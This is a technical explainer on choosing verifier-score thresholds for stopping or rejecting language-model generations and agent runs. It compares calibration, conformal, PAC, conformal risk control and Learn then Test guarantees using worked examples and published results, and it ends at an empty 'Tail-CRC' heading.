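# Do calibrated and PAC confidence thresholds give valid error guarantees for stopping language-model generations?

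## What it means to stop a generation on a confidence score

A language model generates its output token by token and, on longer tasks, one reasoning step or tool call at a time. Many outputs end in a wrong answer, which wastes considerable computation on long tasks. Developers therefore use a separate verifier to score the unfinished output, and they stop the generation when the score crosses a threshold. A threshold such as 0.4 is easy to set but does not by itself guarantee any particular error rate. Several statistical procedures can choose a threshold that keeps an error rate below a chosen level, but they bound different error rates and rely on different assumptions.

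*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) studies a typical case. An agent, meaning a language model that acts through tools, answers questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer requires facts from several documents. The agent can search, look up a passage or submit an answer. After every tool call, Claude Haiku 3.5, a small and now old model, reads the question and the calls so far and returns an estimated probability that the agent will succeed.

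A trajectory is one complete run, from the prompt o₀ to the final answer. The system takes actions a₁, a₂, …, and the tools return outputs o₁, o₂, …. After step t, the verifier v assigns the history Hₜ = (o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ) a score Sₜ = v(Hₜ), where a high score means that success looks likely. The label Y is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the system stops early, Y is based on the answer the trajectory would have reached if left to finish.

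Suppose a system stops any run whose confidence score falls below 0.4, and one run's scores over five calls would be 0.7, 0.6, 0.35, 0.5 and 0.8. The system stops this run at the third call, even though its score would have risen to 0.8 by the fifth.

### Rejecting and halting

The rule in that example is a rejection rule. When the score is low, the run looks likely to fail, so the system abandons it and either submits nothing or starts again. A halting rule instead acts on a high score. The answer looks settled, so the system stops reasoning early and submits its current answer. People confuse the two rules because both save computation and both are called early stopping, but a mistaken rejection discards a run that would have succeeded, while a mistaken halt submits a wrong answer.

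*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) combines both rules in one system for reasoning models. Reasoning stops at the first step where the score reaches an upper threshold λ₊ or falls to a lower threshold λ₋. Stopping at the upper threshold has a loss of 1 if the current answer is wrong and 0 otherwise. The loss for stopping at the lower threshold is the share of steps, from the current one to the end of the budget, at which the model would have had the right answer. If ten steps remain, including the current one, and the model would have been right at four of them, the loss is 0.4.

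That second loss is more lenient than it may look. Stopping a run that would have found the answer only at the last of those ten steps adds only 0.1 to the loss, although it destroys one success. Wang and colleagues point out that the two exits also interact, because the prompts that leave through one threshold change the mix that can reach the other.

*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains a small monitor to reject runs by aborting coding agents that are likely to fail. Let g be the fraction of running cost that the aborts avoid, m the cost of monitoring as a fraction of the same total, and r the fraction of successful runs that the monitor aborts. Rejecting runs this way lowers the cost per solved task only if g > m + r. In one of the paper's comparisons, a strong judging model, Claude Opus 5, avoided 16.0% of the running cost, but monitoring with it cost 44.9% of the same total.

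### Where the score comes from

Most verifiers belong to one of a few families. A process reward model is a language model fine-tuned on trajectories with every step labeled right or wrong. A judging model is a general-purpose model prompted for a score, as in the HotpotQA case. Judges need no training, but their scores tend to be coarse. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that the standard method, which takes the single most probable score token, produced ties in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A threshold must reject either all of the trajectories tied at a given score or none of them.

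Probes read the model's internal activations instead of its text. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) fit a logistic regression to predict eventual failure from the agent's hidden state at the last token of each action. They compare this probe with a behavioural scorer that uses only the average log-probability of the action's tokens, the length of the output, and how often the environment has returned an error. The behavioural scorer was barely better than chance in the first round of interaction and became informative around rounds three and four, by which time over a third of the episodes had finished. The probe did at least as well in the first round as the behavioural scorer did at its later peak. However, part of any probe's success may come from trace length, answer form and problem difficulty. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning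 Failures* (2026) notes that these also predict whether the final answer is right, so a probe can do well without detecting any error in the reasoning.

Token probabilities can also serve as the score. The reasoning systems that Wang and colleagues study interrupt the model's thinking, elicit a trial answer, and use the entropy or confidence of that answer's tokens as the score. This requires access to the token probabilities but no second model.

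Lying between 0 and 1 does not make any of these scores a probability of success, and some do not even measure success. In one setting of *R2V Agent* (2026), the verifier graded individual commands, and the average grade over an episode separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.508. AUROC is the chance that a random success scores above a random failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The verifiers in the experiments of Sadhuka and colleagues had AUROCs from 0.592 to 0.700. These verifiers are useful, but they separate successes from failures far too weakly to make the choice of threshold unimportant.

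### Four error rates from one threshold

Take a rejection rule and 1,000 generations, one per prompt, of which 600 would end correctly and 400 wrongly. The numbers are invented.

| | Rejected | Submitted | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct trajectories | 30 | 570 | 600 |
| Wrong trajectories | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| Total | 190 | 810 | 1,000 |

The false alarm rate is the probability that the rule rejects a correct trajectory at at least one step, here 30 out of 600, or 5%. Power is the probability that the rule rejects an incorrect trajectory, here 160 out of 400, or 40%. The wrong-submission rate is the share of all prompts, including those left unanswered, that receive a wrong answer, here 240 out of 1,000, or 24%. Selective error is the share of submitted answers that are wrong, here 240 out of 810, or 29.6%.

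A developer could thus describe this one threshold as having a 5%, a 24% or a 30% error rate without telling a lie. The rates are linked. With p for the share of correct trajectories, a for the false alarm rate and b for power, the wrong-submission rate is

(1 − p)(1 − b),

and selective error is that quantity divided by the share of prompts that get any answer,

(1 − p)(1 − b) + p(1 − a).

The false alarm rate and power each condition on the true label, so a change in the proportion of correct runs does not by itself change them, but it does change the wrong-submission rate and selective error. Suppose harder prompts arrive and only 300 of the 1,000 trajectories are correct, while the verifier scores correct and wrong ones as before. The false alarm rate is still 5% and power is still 40%, but the wrong-submission rate rises to 42% and selective error to about 60%.

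A rule can also lower the wrong-submission rate without distinguishing correct generations from wrong ones. Rejecting half of the original 1,000 generations at random cuts the rate from 40% to 20%, but selective error stays at 40%. A rule that never rejects has a false alarm rate of zero but no power.

Real runs show the same divergence. Liang and colleagues aimed for a false alarm rate of 5% and applied one fixed threshold to an agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, on software tasks from SWE-bench Verified and part of SWE-bench Pro. Successful runs are typically longer on the SWE-bench Pro tasks. The published percentages and run counts are enough to calculate all four rates.

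| | Verified | Pro |
|---|---:|---:|
| Runs (successes / failures) | 425 (306 / 119) | 213 (144 / 69) |
| Successes rejected | 3 | 40 |
| Failures rejected | 6 | 30 |
| False alarm rate | 1.0% | 27.8% |
| Power | 5.0% | 43.5% |
| Wrong-submission rate | 26.6% | 18.3% |
| Selective error | 27.2% | 27.3% |

The monitor does almost nothing on one benchmark and stops more than a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded on the other, but selective error alone does not show this difference.

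False alarm rate and power measure how well a rule rejects trajectories. A halting rule can produce a wrong submission without rejecting anything, by stopping a trajectory before the model corrects a mistake it would otherwise have fixed. The natural measures for halting are therefore the wrong-submission rate and selective error. The upper-threshold loss of Wang and colleagues is a wrong-submission rate. It counts runs that halted early with a wrong answer and divides by all prompts, including those that never halted early.

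### Calibration data and what a guarantee averages over

Choosing a threshold with a known error rate requires a calibration set of labelled trajectories that were not used to train the verifier. Only the correct trajectories count towards a bound on the false alarm rate, so if an agent succeeds a tenth of the time, a thousand of its trajectories provide about a hundred usable cases.

The calibration set is informative about future runs only if the two are alike in a precise sense, and the weakest standard condition is exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a list of random cases as exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, even though they are not independent. If 99 calibration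 cases and one new case are exchangeable and no scores are tied, the new case's score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100. The chance that it is among the five lowest is therefore exactly 5%, however bad the verifier is.

Here a case is a whole trajectory. Scores within a run depend on one another and come in a fixed order, so a hundred steps from one run can't replace a hundred runs. Repeated attempts at one task cause a similar but milder problem, because they resemble each other more than they resemble an attempt at a new task. Ruan and colleagues had eight attempts per task in one of their environments, and they kept all attempts at a task on the same side of every data split. The condition fails completely when the calibration runs come from elsewhere. The 90 successful runs used to set the frozen threshold in the table above came from SWE-rebench, a third collection of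 tasks, so Liang and colleagues describe their 5% as an empirical target with no guarantee under such a shift.

Even when exchangeability holds, a 5% bound holds only on average over prompts. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the example of a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. A procedure that is always right about A and always wrong about B is right 90% of the time. Similarly, suppose 60 of the 600 correct trajectories above answer questions in a rare language. All 30 false alarms could be among those 60. The false alarm rate would still be 5%, but users of that language would lose half of their correct answers.

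A guarantee for each prompt would be preferable, but Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no procedure can usefully provide one without further assumptions when inputs vary continuously. Prompts that almost never recur come close to that case. The proof adds a small amount of probability to the data distribution, concentrated on one input and one outcome, and so small that the calibration set almost certainly misses it. The guarantee must still hold for that input, and since no procedure can detect the addition, a procedure with the guarantee has to act everywhere as if one were present. Their theorem concerns sets of predicted labels, but the argument also applies to rejection. A rule whose false alarm rate stayed below α for every prompt, under every distribution, could not reject any trajectory with probability above α. Its power would therefore be at most α, which rejecting at random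 with probability α also achieves.

Guarantees for groups are feasible if the groups are fixed in advance and each has its own threshold. Each group then needs roughly 1/α correct calibration trajectories, or about 20 at α = 5%, before its threshold can reject anything.

The average may also run over calibration sets, as it does in the error bound for a conformal threshold, which comes from ranked calibration scores. The true error rate with a developer's own calibration set may therefore be above or below that average. Angelopoulos and Bates find that with 1,000 calibration cases and a 10% error target, the true error rate is typically between 8% and 12%. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") threshold accounts for this variation by keeping the true error rate at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set.

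The question is which of the four rates a threshold bounds, given the procedure that produced it, and whether that bound still holds when the system checks the score at every step or when the prompts no longer resemble the calibration set.

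## Why a calibrated score does not fix the false alarm rate

Raw verifier scores are often not probabilities of success. Converting them into probabilities and rejecting any trajectory that scores at or below the acceptable error rate still does not control the false alarm rate. If the scores are calibrated and the threshold is 0.05, on average at most 5% of the rejected trajectories would have been correct. The false alarm rate is the fraction of all correct trajectories that are rejected, and it can be much higher than 5%.

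### Measuring calibration

A score S is calibrated if Pr(Y = 1 | S = s) = s for every value s that the verifier gives. For example, 70% of the trajectories that score 0.7 succeed. For an unfinished trajectory, the probability of success depends on both the text so far and the language model that will write the rest.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts cases into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases:

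ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |average score in bin − success rate in bin|

Suppose 300 trajectories score about 0.25 and 75 of them succeed, while another 100 score about 0.85 and only 60 succeed. The gap between score and success rate is zero in the first bin and 0.25 in the second, so the ECE is 0.25 × 100/400, or about 0.06.

A verifier can have a low ECE without being useful. If 60% of trajectories succeed, a verifier that scores every one 0.6 has an ECE of zero, but its scores do not separate successes from failures. For this reason, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, report ECE but do not rank methods by it. They prefer measures such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between score and outcome, which is 0.24 for the constant verifier and 0 for a perfect one.

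### Recalibrating with isotonic regression

Isotonic regression fits a map from raw scores to success rates, assuming only that a higher raw score never means a lower chance of success. The example below applies it to eight invented trajectories, with 1 marking a success.

| Raw score | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
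| Recalibrated score | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The algorithm sorts the cases by raw score and starts with each outcome as its own estimate. Moving from left to right, it replaces an estimate and the next one with their average whenever the first is higher. The 1 at 0.4 comes before a 0, so both become 1/2. The 1 at 0.7 also comes before a 0, so those two become 1/2 as well. That is lower than the 1 at 0.6, so the algorithm replaces all three with their average, 2/3. The result is the nondecreasing sequence closest to the outcomes in squared error.

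Within each merged block, the recalibrated score equals the success rate in the data used for fitting. On new data, the two match only approximately. In this example, the recalibrated score of 0 is based on two failures.

The map also never reverses the order of two scores, so for a single check, any threshold on the recalibrated score is equivalent to some threshold on the raw score. Recalibration changes the threshold's numerical value but adds no new combinations of false alarm rate and power.

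As a baseline, Sadhuka and colleagues recalibrated the verifier by isotonic regression and rejected a trajectory if its new score ever fell below the target false alarm rate. The actual rate exceeded the target, for instance on the MATH competition problems at a target of 50%. Checking the score at every step contributes to such failures, but they can also happen with only one check.

### What calibration gives for one check

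Let the system check each trajectory once and reject it if its calibrated score is at most a. Write r for the share of all trajectories that it rejects and p for the share that are correct. Each rejected trajectory has a chance of success of at most a, so at most a fraction a of the rejected trajectories are correct. As a share of all trajectories, the correct ones that the system rejects therefore make up at most a × r. The false alarm rate divides this share by p:

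false alarm rate ≤ a × r / p

The bound is at most a only if the system rejects no more trajectories than the agent gets right. In the earlier table of 1,000 generations, 30 of the 190 rejected generations (16%) were correct, but the false alarm rate was only 5% because 600 generations were correct overall. When successes are so rare that r/p exceeds 1, the false alarm rate is higher than the share of rejected generations that were correct.

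Sadhuka and colleagues give an extreme case in which a perfectly calibrated verifier gives 99% of trajectories a score of 0.005 and the remaining 1% a score of 0.5. The developer wants a false alarm rate of 1% and rejects everything at or below 0.01. Out of 100,000 trajectories, 495 of the 99,000 with the low score are correct, as are 500 of the 1,000 with the high score. The rule therefore rejects 495 of the 995 correct trajectories, a false alarm rate of about 50%, even though only one in 200 rejections is a mistake.

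Calibration does bound a different error rate, the selective error, which is the fraction of submitted answers that are wrong. Every submitted trajectory has a calibrated score above a, so more than a fraction a of the submitted answers are correct, and the selective error is below 1 − a. For example, a developer who rejects every trajectory with a calibrated score of 0.9 or lower can expect fewer than 10% of the submitted answers to be wrong.

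### Repairing the threshold with the base rate

The share of correct trajectories, p, is also called the base rate, and knowing it is enough to repair the threshold. At least a fraction 1 − a of the rejected trajectories are wrong, and wrong trajectories make up only 1 − p of the total. The system therefore cannot reject more than (1 − p)/(1 − a) of all trajectories. Putting this in place of r gives

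false alarm rate ≤ [a / (1 − a)] × [(1 − p) / p]

To keep the false alarm rate at or below a target α, the developer sets the right-hand side equal to α and solves for the threshold:

a = αp / (1 − p + αp)

The table applies both formulas to a target of 5%.

| Share correct | Highest possible false alarm rate when rejecting at 0.05 | Repaired threshold |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 1.3% | 0.167 |
| 50% | 5.3% | 0.048 |
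| 20% | 21% | 0.012 |
| 1% | 100% | 0.0005 |

Without the correction, the threshold is needlessly cautious for an agent that usually succeeds and dangerous for one that usually fails. Sadhuka and colleagues build the same correction into their method, which multiplies the estimated odds of failure by p/(1 − p) before comparing them with a threshold.

The repair cannot add information that the score lacks. In the two-score example with a target of 1%, the repaired threshold is about 0.0001, so the system never rejects anything and has no power. No other cutoff would help, because the low-scoring trajectories all have the same score, and rejecting them would reject at least half of all the correct trajectories.

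A developer who also knows how the scores are distributed can calculate the false alarm rate exactly. With a calibrated score, the expected number of successes in any group is the sum of that group's scores, so the false alarm rate is the sum of the rejected scores divided by the sum of all scores, which is 495/995 in the example. The calculation needs no labels beyond those used for calibration.

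Both repairs depend on very accurate calibration at the lowest scores. Suppose 20% of trajectories are correct and 60% of all trajectories score 0.01, which is below the repaired threshold of 0.012. If the score is calibrated, rejecting that group gives a false alarm rate of 0.6 × 0.01/0.2, or 3%. If 5% of the group are correct instead, the rate is 15%. This calibration error adds only 0.024 to the ECE, so a verifier can seem well calibrated overall and still have a false alarm rate three times the target.

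### Calibration is not discrimination

Power depends on how well the score separates correct trajectories from wrong ones, which is called discrimination. AUROC measures discrimination and does not depend on calibration. Sadhuka and colleagues report both AUROC and calibration for their six verifiers, averaged over all steps. Claude Haiku 3.5 supplied the scores on three datasets, and a process reward model supplied them on the others.

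| Dataset | Verifier | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| MedQA | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.700 | 0.021 |
| MATH | Process reward model | 0.692 | 0.184 |
| HotpotQA | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.654 | 0.137 |
| AIME | Process reward model | 0.624 | 0.083 |
| GSM8k | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.602 | 0.053 |
| MMLU-Pro | Process reward model | 0.592 | 0.086 |

The verifiers for MedQA (medical exam questions) and MATH separate successes from failures about equally well, though the ECE on MATH is almost nine times as high. On GSM8k (school math problems), the verifier has the second-lowest ECE and the second-lowest AUROC. Isotonic regression could remove most of the calibration error on MATH, but it would barely improve how well the GSM8k verifier separates successes from failures, which is weak.

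Training can even improve a score's calibration while making it worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration*, sampled many answers to each question and trained models to predict from a single answer how strongly the samples agreed with it. For a small DeepSeek model on the MathQA benchmark, ECE fell from 0.132 to 0.043, but AUROC also fell, from 0.789 to 0.661. The training changed the model's answers as well as its confidence, so these differences may not come from the confidence scores alone. Still, a developer who looked only at ECE would have missed a large loss in the ability to pick out wrong answers.

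### Why process reward models are overconfident

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) measured calibration at intermediate steps. They had six language models write eight solutions to each problem. From every step of every solution, they sampled eight continuations and treated the share that reached the right answer as the true chance of success. They compared this share with the score from a process reward model, mainly Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

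The scores were too high, especially for weak language models and hard problems. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from 0.24 to 0.51 on the harder AIME contests of 2024 and 2025.

One cause is that the reward model does not know who will finish the solution. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error into two parts. With R for the reward model's score, q₁ for the chance of success under the model that generated its training labels, and q₂ for the chance under the model now in use,

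R − q₂ = (R − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

Imperfect training causes the first part of the error. The second appears whenever the two models differ in ability. If a strong model would finish a partial solution correctly 80% of the time and a weak one 50% of the time, a reward model that perfectly predicts the strong model's chances is still 0.3 too high for the weak one. In Qiao and colleagues' experiments, errors centred on zero when the same model supplied the labels and the continuations on familiar problems, and became positive when a weaker model wrote the continuations.

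Park and colleagues corrected the scores by fine-tuning the reward model on 500 MATH training problems, using the success rates of the particular language model in question. The fine-tuned reward model predicts the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the chance of success, so a cautious user can act on the lowest. With the median as the score, ECE fell to between 0.09 and 0.15 on MATH500 and to 0.10 or less on AIME. Isotonic regression and other simple corrections did worse, particularly on AIME, because they apply the same adjustment to every problem while the overconfidence varies between problems. The lowest ECE on AIME, 0.004, was for a language model that solves 0.4% of the problems, so predicting failure every time would do about as well.

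Later results on harder problems are less encouraging. In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) replaced the fixed percentiles with a full distribution over the chance of success. In their setup, where baseline errors differ from Park's, this cut ECE on AIME by about half on average, but ECE stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for five of the six language models. They also note that their correction cannot fix a reward model that ranks solutions badly.

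Correcting a verifier's overconfidence lowers its scores, so a system that keeps the same rejection threshold rejects more trajectories, including more correct ones. If recalibration lowers every score, the false alarm rate can only rise or stay the same. Developers who recalibrate a verifier therefore need to choose the threshold again.

### Training for better confidence

Another approach is to train the reasoning model so that its confidence better indicates whether it is correct. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) first measures the effect of ordinary reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers. Across five mathematics benchmarks, this training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 54.3% to 62.1%, but also raised its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.101 to 0.130.

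Their alternative interrupts the reasoning at several points and forces the model to answer a few times at each. A small probe on the model's hidden state is trained to predict the share of these answers that are right. The reasoning model then gets an extra reward for how much higher the probe's average confidence is at points where at least half of the answers are right than at the other points. This method reached nearly the same accuracy, 61.8%, with an ECE of 0.091.

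The gap bonus rewards separation, and only the probe's own training pushes a confidence of 0.7 towards meaning a 70% chance of success. Rewarding the reasoning model instead for matching confidence to the success rate at each point gave an ECE of 0.171 on AIME 2025, compared with 0.123 for the gap bonus. Neither reward bounds the false alarm rate, since a threshold on the probe's confidence still needs the base-rate correction or some other procedure.

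### What calibration is good for

A calibrated score makes a threshold interpretable. Suppose finishing a run costs another $2 and a correct answer is worth $20. Continuing is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 10%, so a developer who wants to maximize expected value at a single check should stop any run with a calibrated score below 0.1. The base rate doesn't matter here because the decision depends only on this run's chance of success, which the calibrated score estimates.

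Calibrated scores can also help a system decide how many answers to sample. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is log(0.01)/log(1 − p), rounded up, which gives 7 attempts at p = 0.5 and 44 at p = 0.1. Park and colleagues used this formula with a maximum of 64 attempts, then had the original reward model pick the best answer. On MATH500, Llama-3.1-8B was right 46.6% of the time with one attempt and 64.4% with all 64. The uncalibrated scores overestimated p so much that the system stopped after about one attempt and gained almost nothing. With calibrated scores, it used 36% of the full budget and reached 62.2%. On AIME, the calibrated system used over 90% of the budget for every language model, so it saved little. Picking the best of several finished answers needs no calibration, because only the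 order of the scores matters.

Some of the benefit credited to calibration comes from using confidence at all. In one test by Huang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B sampled answers to MathQA questions until one had a high enough confidence score. Accuracy was 83.6% with the newly trained scores and 83.4% with the original ones, compared with 81.0% for standard best-of-N sampling at the same average budget.

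Wang, Zuo and colleagues also tested their model with early-exit thresholds on AMC contest problems. They set the thresholds with a statistical procedure that controls the error rate even when the score is badly calibrated. Every model they compared stayed within the error limit. The model trained only on final answers was more conservative than necessary and used more tokens at similar accuracy. The model trained with the gap bonus saved more tokens, even though it was less well calibrated on AMC (ECE of 0.070 against 0.045). The error guarantee came from the threshold procedure, and the quality of the confidence signal affected only the savings.

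## How conformal and PAC thresholds bound the error of one decision

A developer can bound the false alarm rate without calibrated probabilities by ranking the scores of correct calibration trajectories. Suppose a verifier scores each output once, after the trajectory finishes, and the system rejects any output scoring below a threshold. The developer has 300 correct calibration trajectories and wants a false alarm rate of at most α = 5%.

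### The conformal threshold

Adding one new correct trajectory to the 300 calibration trajectories gives 301 exchangeable scores, and if none tie, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank. If the threshold is the j-th lowest calibration score, the new trajectory falls below it exactly when its score is among the j lowest of the 301, which happens with probability j/301. The largest j that keeps this probability at or below 5% is 15, since 15/301 is 4.98% and 16/301 is 5.32%. In general, for n calibration scores and a target error rate α, j is (n + 1)α rounded down.

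The extra 1 in n + 1 accounts for the new trajectory. A developer who set the threshold so that 5% of the calibration scores (15 of 300) fell below it would be using the 16th-lowest score and would slightly exceed the target.

The literature usually states the rule for scores that are high when something is wrong. The threshold is then the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th lowest score, where the brackets mean rounding up, and the system rejects anything above it. In this example, that is the 286th lowest of 300 scores, or the 15th highest. Angelopoulos and Bates present this one-sided version as outlier detection, in which the developer calibrates on clean cases only and flags a new case that scores higher than nearly all of them.

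The 4.98% false alarm rate is an average over calibration sets. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of the true rate across those sets. With 300 trajectories, the true rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters 15 and 286, which has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets therefore produce a threshold whose true false alarm rate is above 5%.

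### The PAC threshold

Most developers calibrate once and then use the threshold for a long time, so they may find a nearly even chance of missing the target unacceptable. A PAC threshold limits that chance to a chosen δ, here also 5%.

Let q be the score that exactly 5% of all correct trajectories fall below. Any threshold at or below q is safe. The j-th lowest calibration score is above q only if fewer than j of the 300 calibration scores are below q. Each score independently has a 5% chance of being below q, so the number below q follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 15. The 9th-lowest score is above q if 8 or fewer scores are below q, which has a 3.4% chance. For the 10th-lowest score, the chance is 6.5%. The PAC threshold is therefore the 9th-lowest score.

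Sadhuka and colleagues set their threshold with this binomial calculation. With their reversed scores, the threshold is the 292nd of 300. They apply the calculation to the extreme score of each whole trajectory, but it is the same when each trajectory has only one score. The calculation requires independent calibration trajectories, while the conformal threshold requires only exchangeable ones.

The table compares the two thresholds at α = δ = 5%, assuming no ties.

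| Correct calibration trajectories | Conformal threshold | Average false alarm rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% | PAC threshold | Average false alarm rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 59 | 3rd lowest | 5.0% | 43% | Lowest | 1.7% | 5% |
| 100 | 5th lowest | 5.0% | 44% | 2nd lowest | 2.0% | 4% |
| 300 | 15th lowest | 5.0% | 46% | 9th lowest | 3.0% | 3% |
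| 1,000 | 50th lowest | 5.0% | 48% | 39th lowest | 3.9% | 4% |

More calibration data makes the PAC threshold less conservative. With the conformal threshold, the error rate is no less likely to exceed its target, but any excess is typically smaller.

With fewer than 59 correct trajectories, no PAC threshold exists at these levels. The most cautious threshold available from the data is the lowest calibration score, and even that is too high if all n calibration scores lie above q. The probability of this is 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 trajectories and 4.8% for 59. Below 59, the algorithm of Sadhuka and colleagues returns an infinite threshold, so the system never rejects anything.

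The general requirement is n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α). Reducing δ to 1% raises the minimum from 59 to 90, while reducing α to 1% instead raises it to 299. By comparison, a conformal threshold at 5% needs 19 correct trajectories.

Neither threshold guarantees any power. If the scores were pure noise, the conformal threshold would reject about 5% of the correct trajectories and about 5% of the wrong ones.

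### Conformal risk control

Many developers care more about wrong answers that reach users than about false alarms. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the rank argument to any bounded loss that never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious. Here the loss is 1 if the system submits a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, and a more cautious threshold is a higher one. Raising the threshold can only turn submitted answers into withheld ones, so the loss never rises.

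Let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on calibration case i at threshold λ, and let B be the largest possible loss. The rule picks the least cautious λ that satisfies

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

In effect, the developer adds one imaginary case with the worst possible loss. The expected loss on a new case is then at most α.

The proof compares this threshold with an ideal one that the developer could set if they also knew the new case's loss. The ideal threshold is the least cautious one at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. The real rule uses B in place of the unknown loss, so its threshold is at least as cautious as the ideal one, and its loss on the new case is no higher. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases, so its expected loss at the ideal threshold is the average of all n + 1 losses, which is at most α.

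When the loss is a false alarm on a correct trajectory, the rule gives exactly the conformal threshold. It also covers partial losses. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated an image model on 1,000 scans of gut polyps to miss at most 10% of the polyp pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many individual splits therefore exceeded 10% even though the average met the target, as also happens with the conformal threshold.

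### Upper confidence bounds and Learn then Test

An upper confidence bound gives the PAC version of the same guarantee. For each threshold, the developer uses the calibration losses to calculate a bound that the true error rate exceeds with probability at most δ. If the loss never increases as the threshold becomes more cautious, the developer can use the least cautious threshold whose bound is at most α.

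Bounds differ in how much data they need. The simplest, Hoeffding's, adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the observed error rate. With 300 cases and δ = 5%, this adds 7.1 percentage points, so the bound could not certify a 5% error rate even if the calibration set contained no errors. For losses that are always 0 or 1, the binomial distribution gives a much tighter bound, which can certify a 5% error rate with up to 8 errors in the 300 cases. Applied to false alarms, this bound gives the PAC threshold derived above.

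Some error rates do not fall steadily as the threshold becomes more cautious. For these, *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) chooses the threshold by hypothesis testing. The developer lists candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data. The null hypothesis for each candidate is that its error rate is above α. The developer then calculates a p-value for each candidate. For a 0-or-1 loss, this is the chance of seeing as few errors as were observed, or fewer, if the true rate were exactly α. The developer keeps only the thresholds whose p-values are small enough to reject the null hypothesis.

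Choosing among many candidate thresholds requires a correction because an unsafe one can pass its test by luck. Suppose ten thresholds are all slightly too risky and each has a 5% chance of passing. If the tests were independent, at least one threshold would pass about 40% of the time, and a developer would then choose an unsafe threshold. The tests use the same calibration data, so the chance is usually smaller, but it can still be well above 5%.

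The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidate thresholds, so with δ = 5% and ten candidates, each must pass at 0.5%. The chance that any unsafe threshold passes is then at most 5%. Because this bound holds for all the thresholds at once, the developer can choose the passing threshold that allows the most answers to be submitted, and can use the same data to compare them.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ. The developer tests the candidates in an order chosen beforehand, usually starting with the most cautious, and stops at the first failure. An unsafe threshold can be accepted only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. Stopping at the first failure can miss a good threshold if the error rate goes up and down along the sequence, but not if it rises steadily.

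The table shows how many errors each procedure allows in 300 calibration cases when α = δ = 5%.

| Procedure | Errors allowed |
|---|---:|
| Conformal risk control | 14 |
| Binomial test, alone or in a fixed sequence | 8 |
| Ten binomial tests with the Bonferroni correction | 5 |
| Hoeffding bound | No threshold qualifies |

Learn then Test also works for systems with several thresholds or several error limits. For each combination of thresholds, the null hypothesis is that at least one error rate exceeds its limit.

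### Conformal abstention

In an early study, *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) applied conformal risk control to language models. They asked Google's Gemini Pro for one main answer and ten further samples, then had the same model count how many samples agreed with the main answer. The system abstained if the count was too low. The loss was 1 for a submitted wrong answer, so the guarantee applied to the wrong-submission rate.

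One test used Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when a person could have visited a place. With a 10% target and 3,200 calibration questions, the agreement score gave a wrong-submission rate of 8.2% and an abstention rate of 11.7%. Using the answer's log-probability as the score gave a similar wrong-submission rate of 8.4%, but a higher abstention rate of 21.9%. The two scores performed about equally well on TriviaQA, where answers are short.

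Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also tested upper confidence bounds, but their results for small calibration sets are hard to reconcile with the theory. A model with a 10% error rate answers ten questions without a mistake 35% of the time, so ten calibration questions are too few to certify a 10% limit with 95% confidence. A valid procedure would abstain on every question, but the paper reports an average wrong-submission rate of 12.3% for one of the bounds at that sample size.

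The guarantee also depends on how answers are graded. On Temporal Sequences, a language model graded each answer by comparing it with the reference. The researchers checked 100 answers by hand and chose a setting at which the grader made four mistakes. They calculated that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher on average than the measured one.

### Tail-CRC

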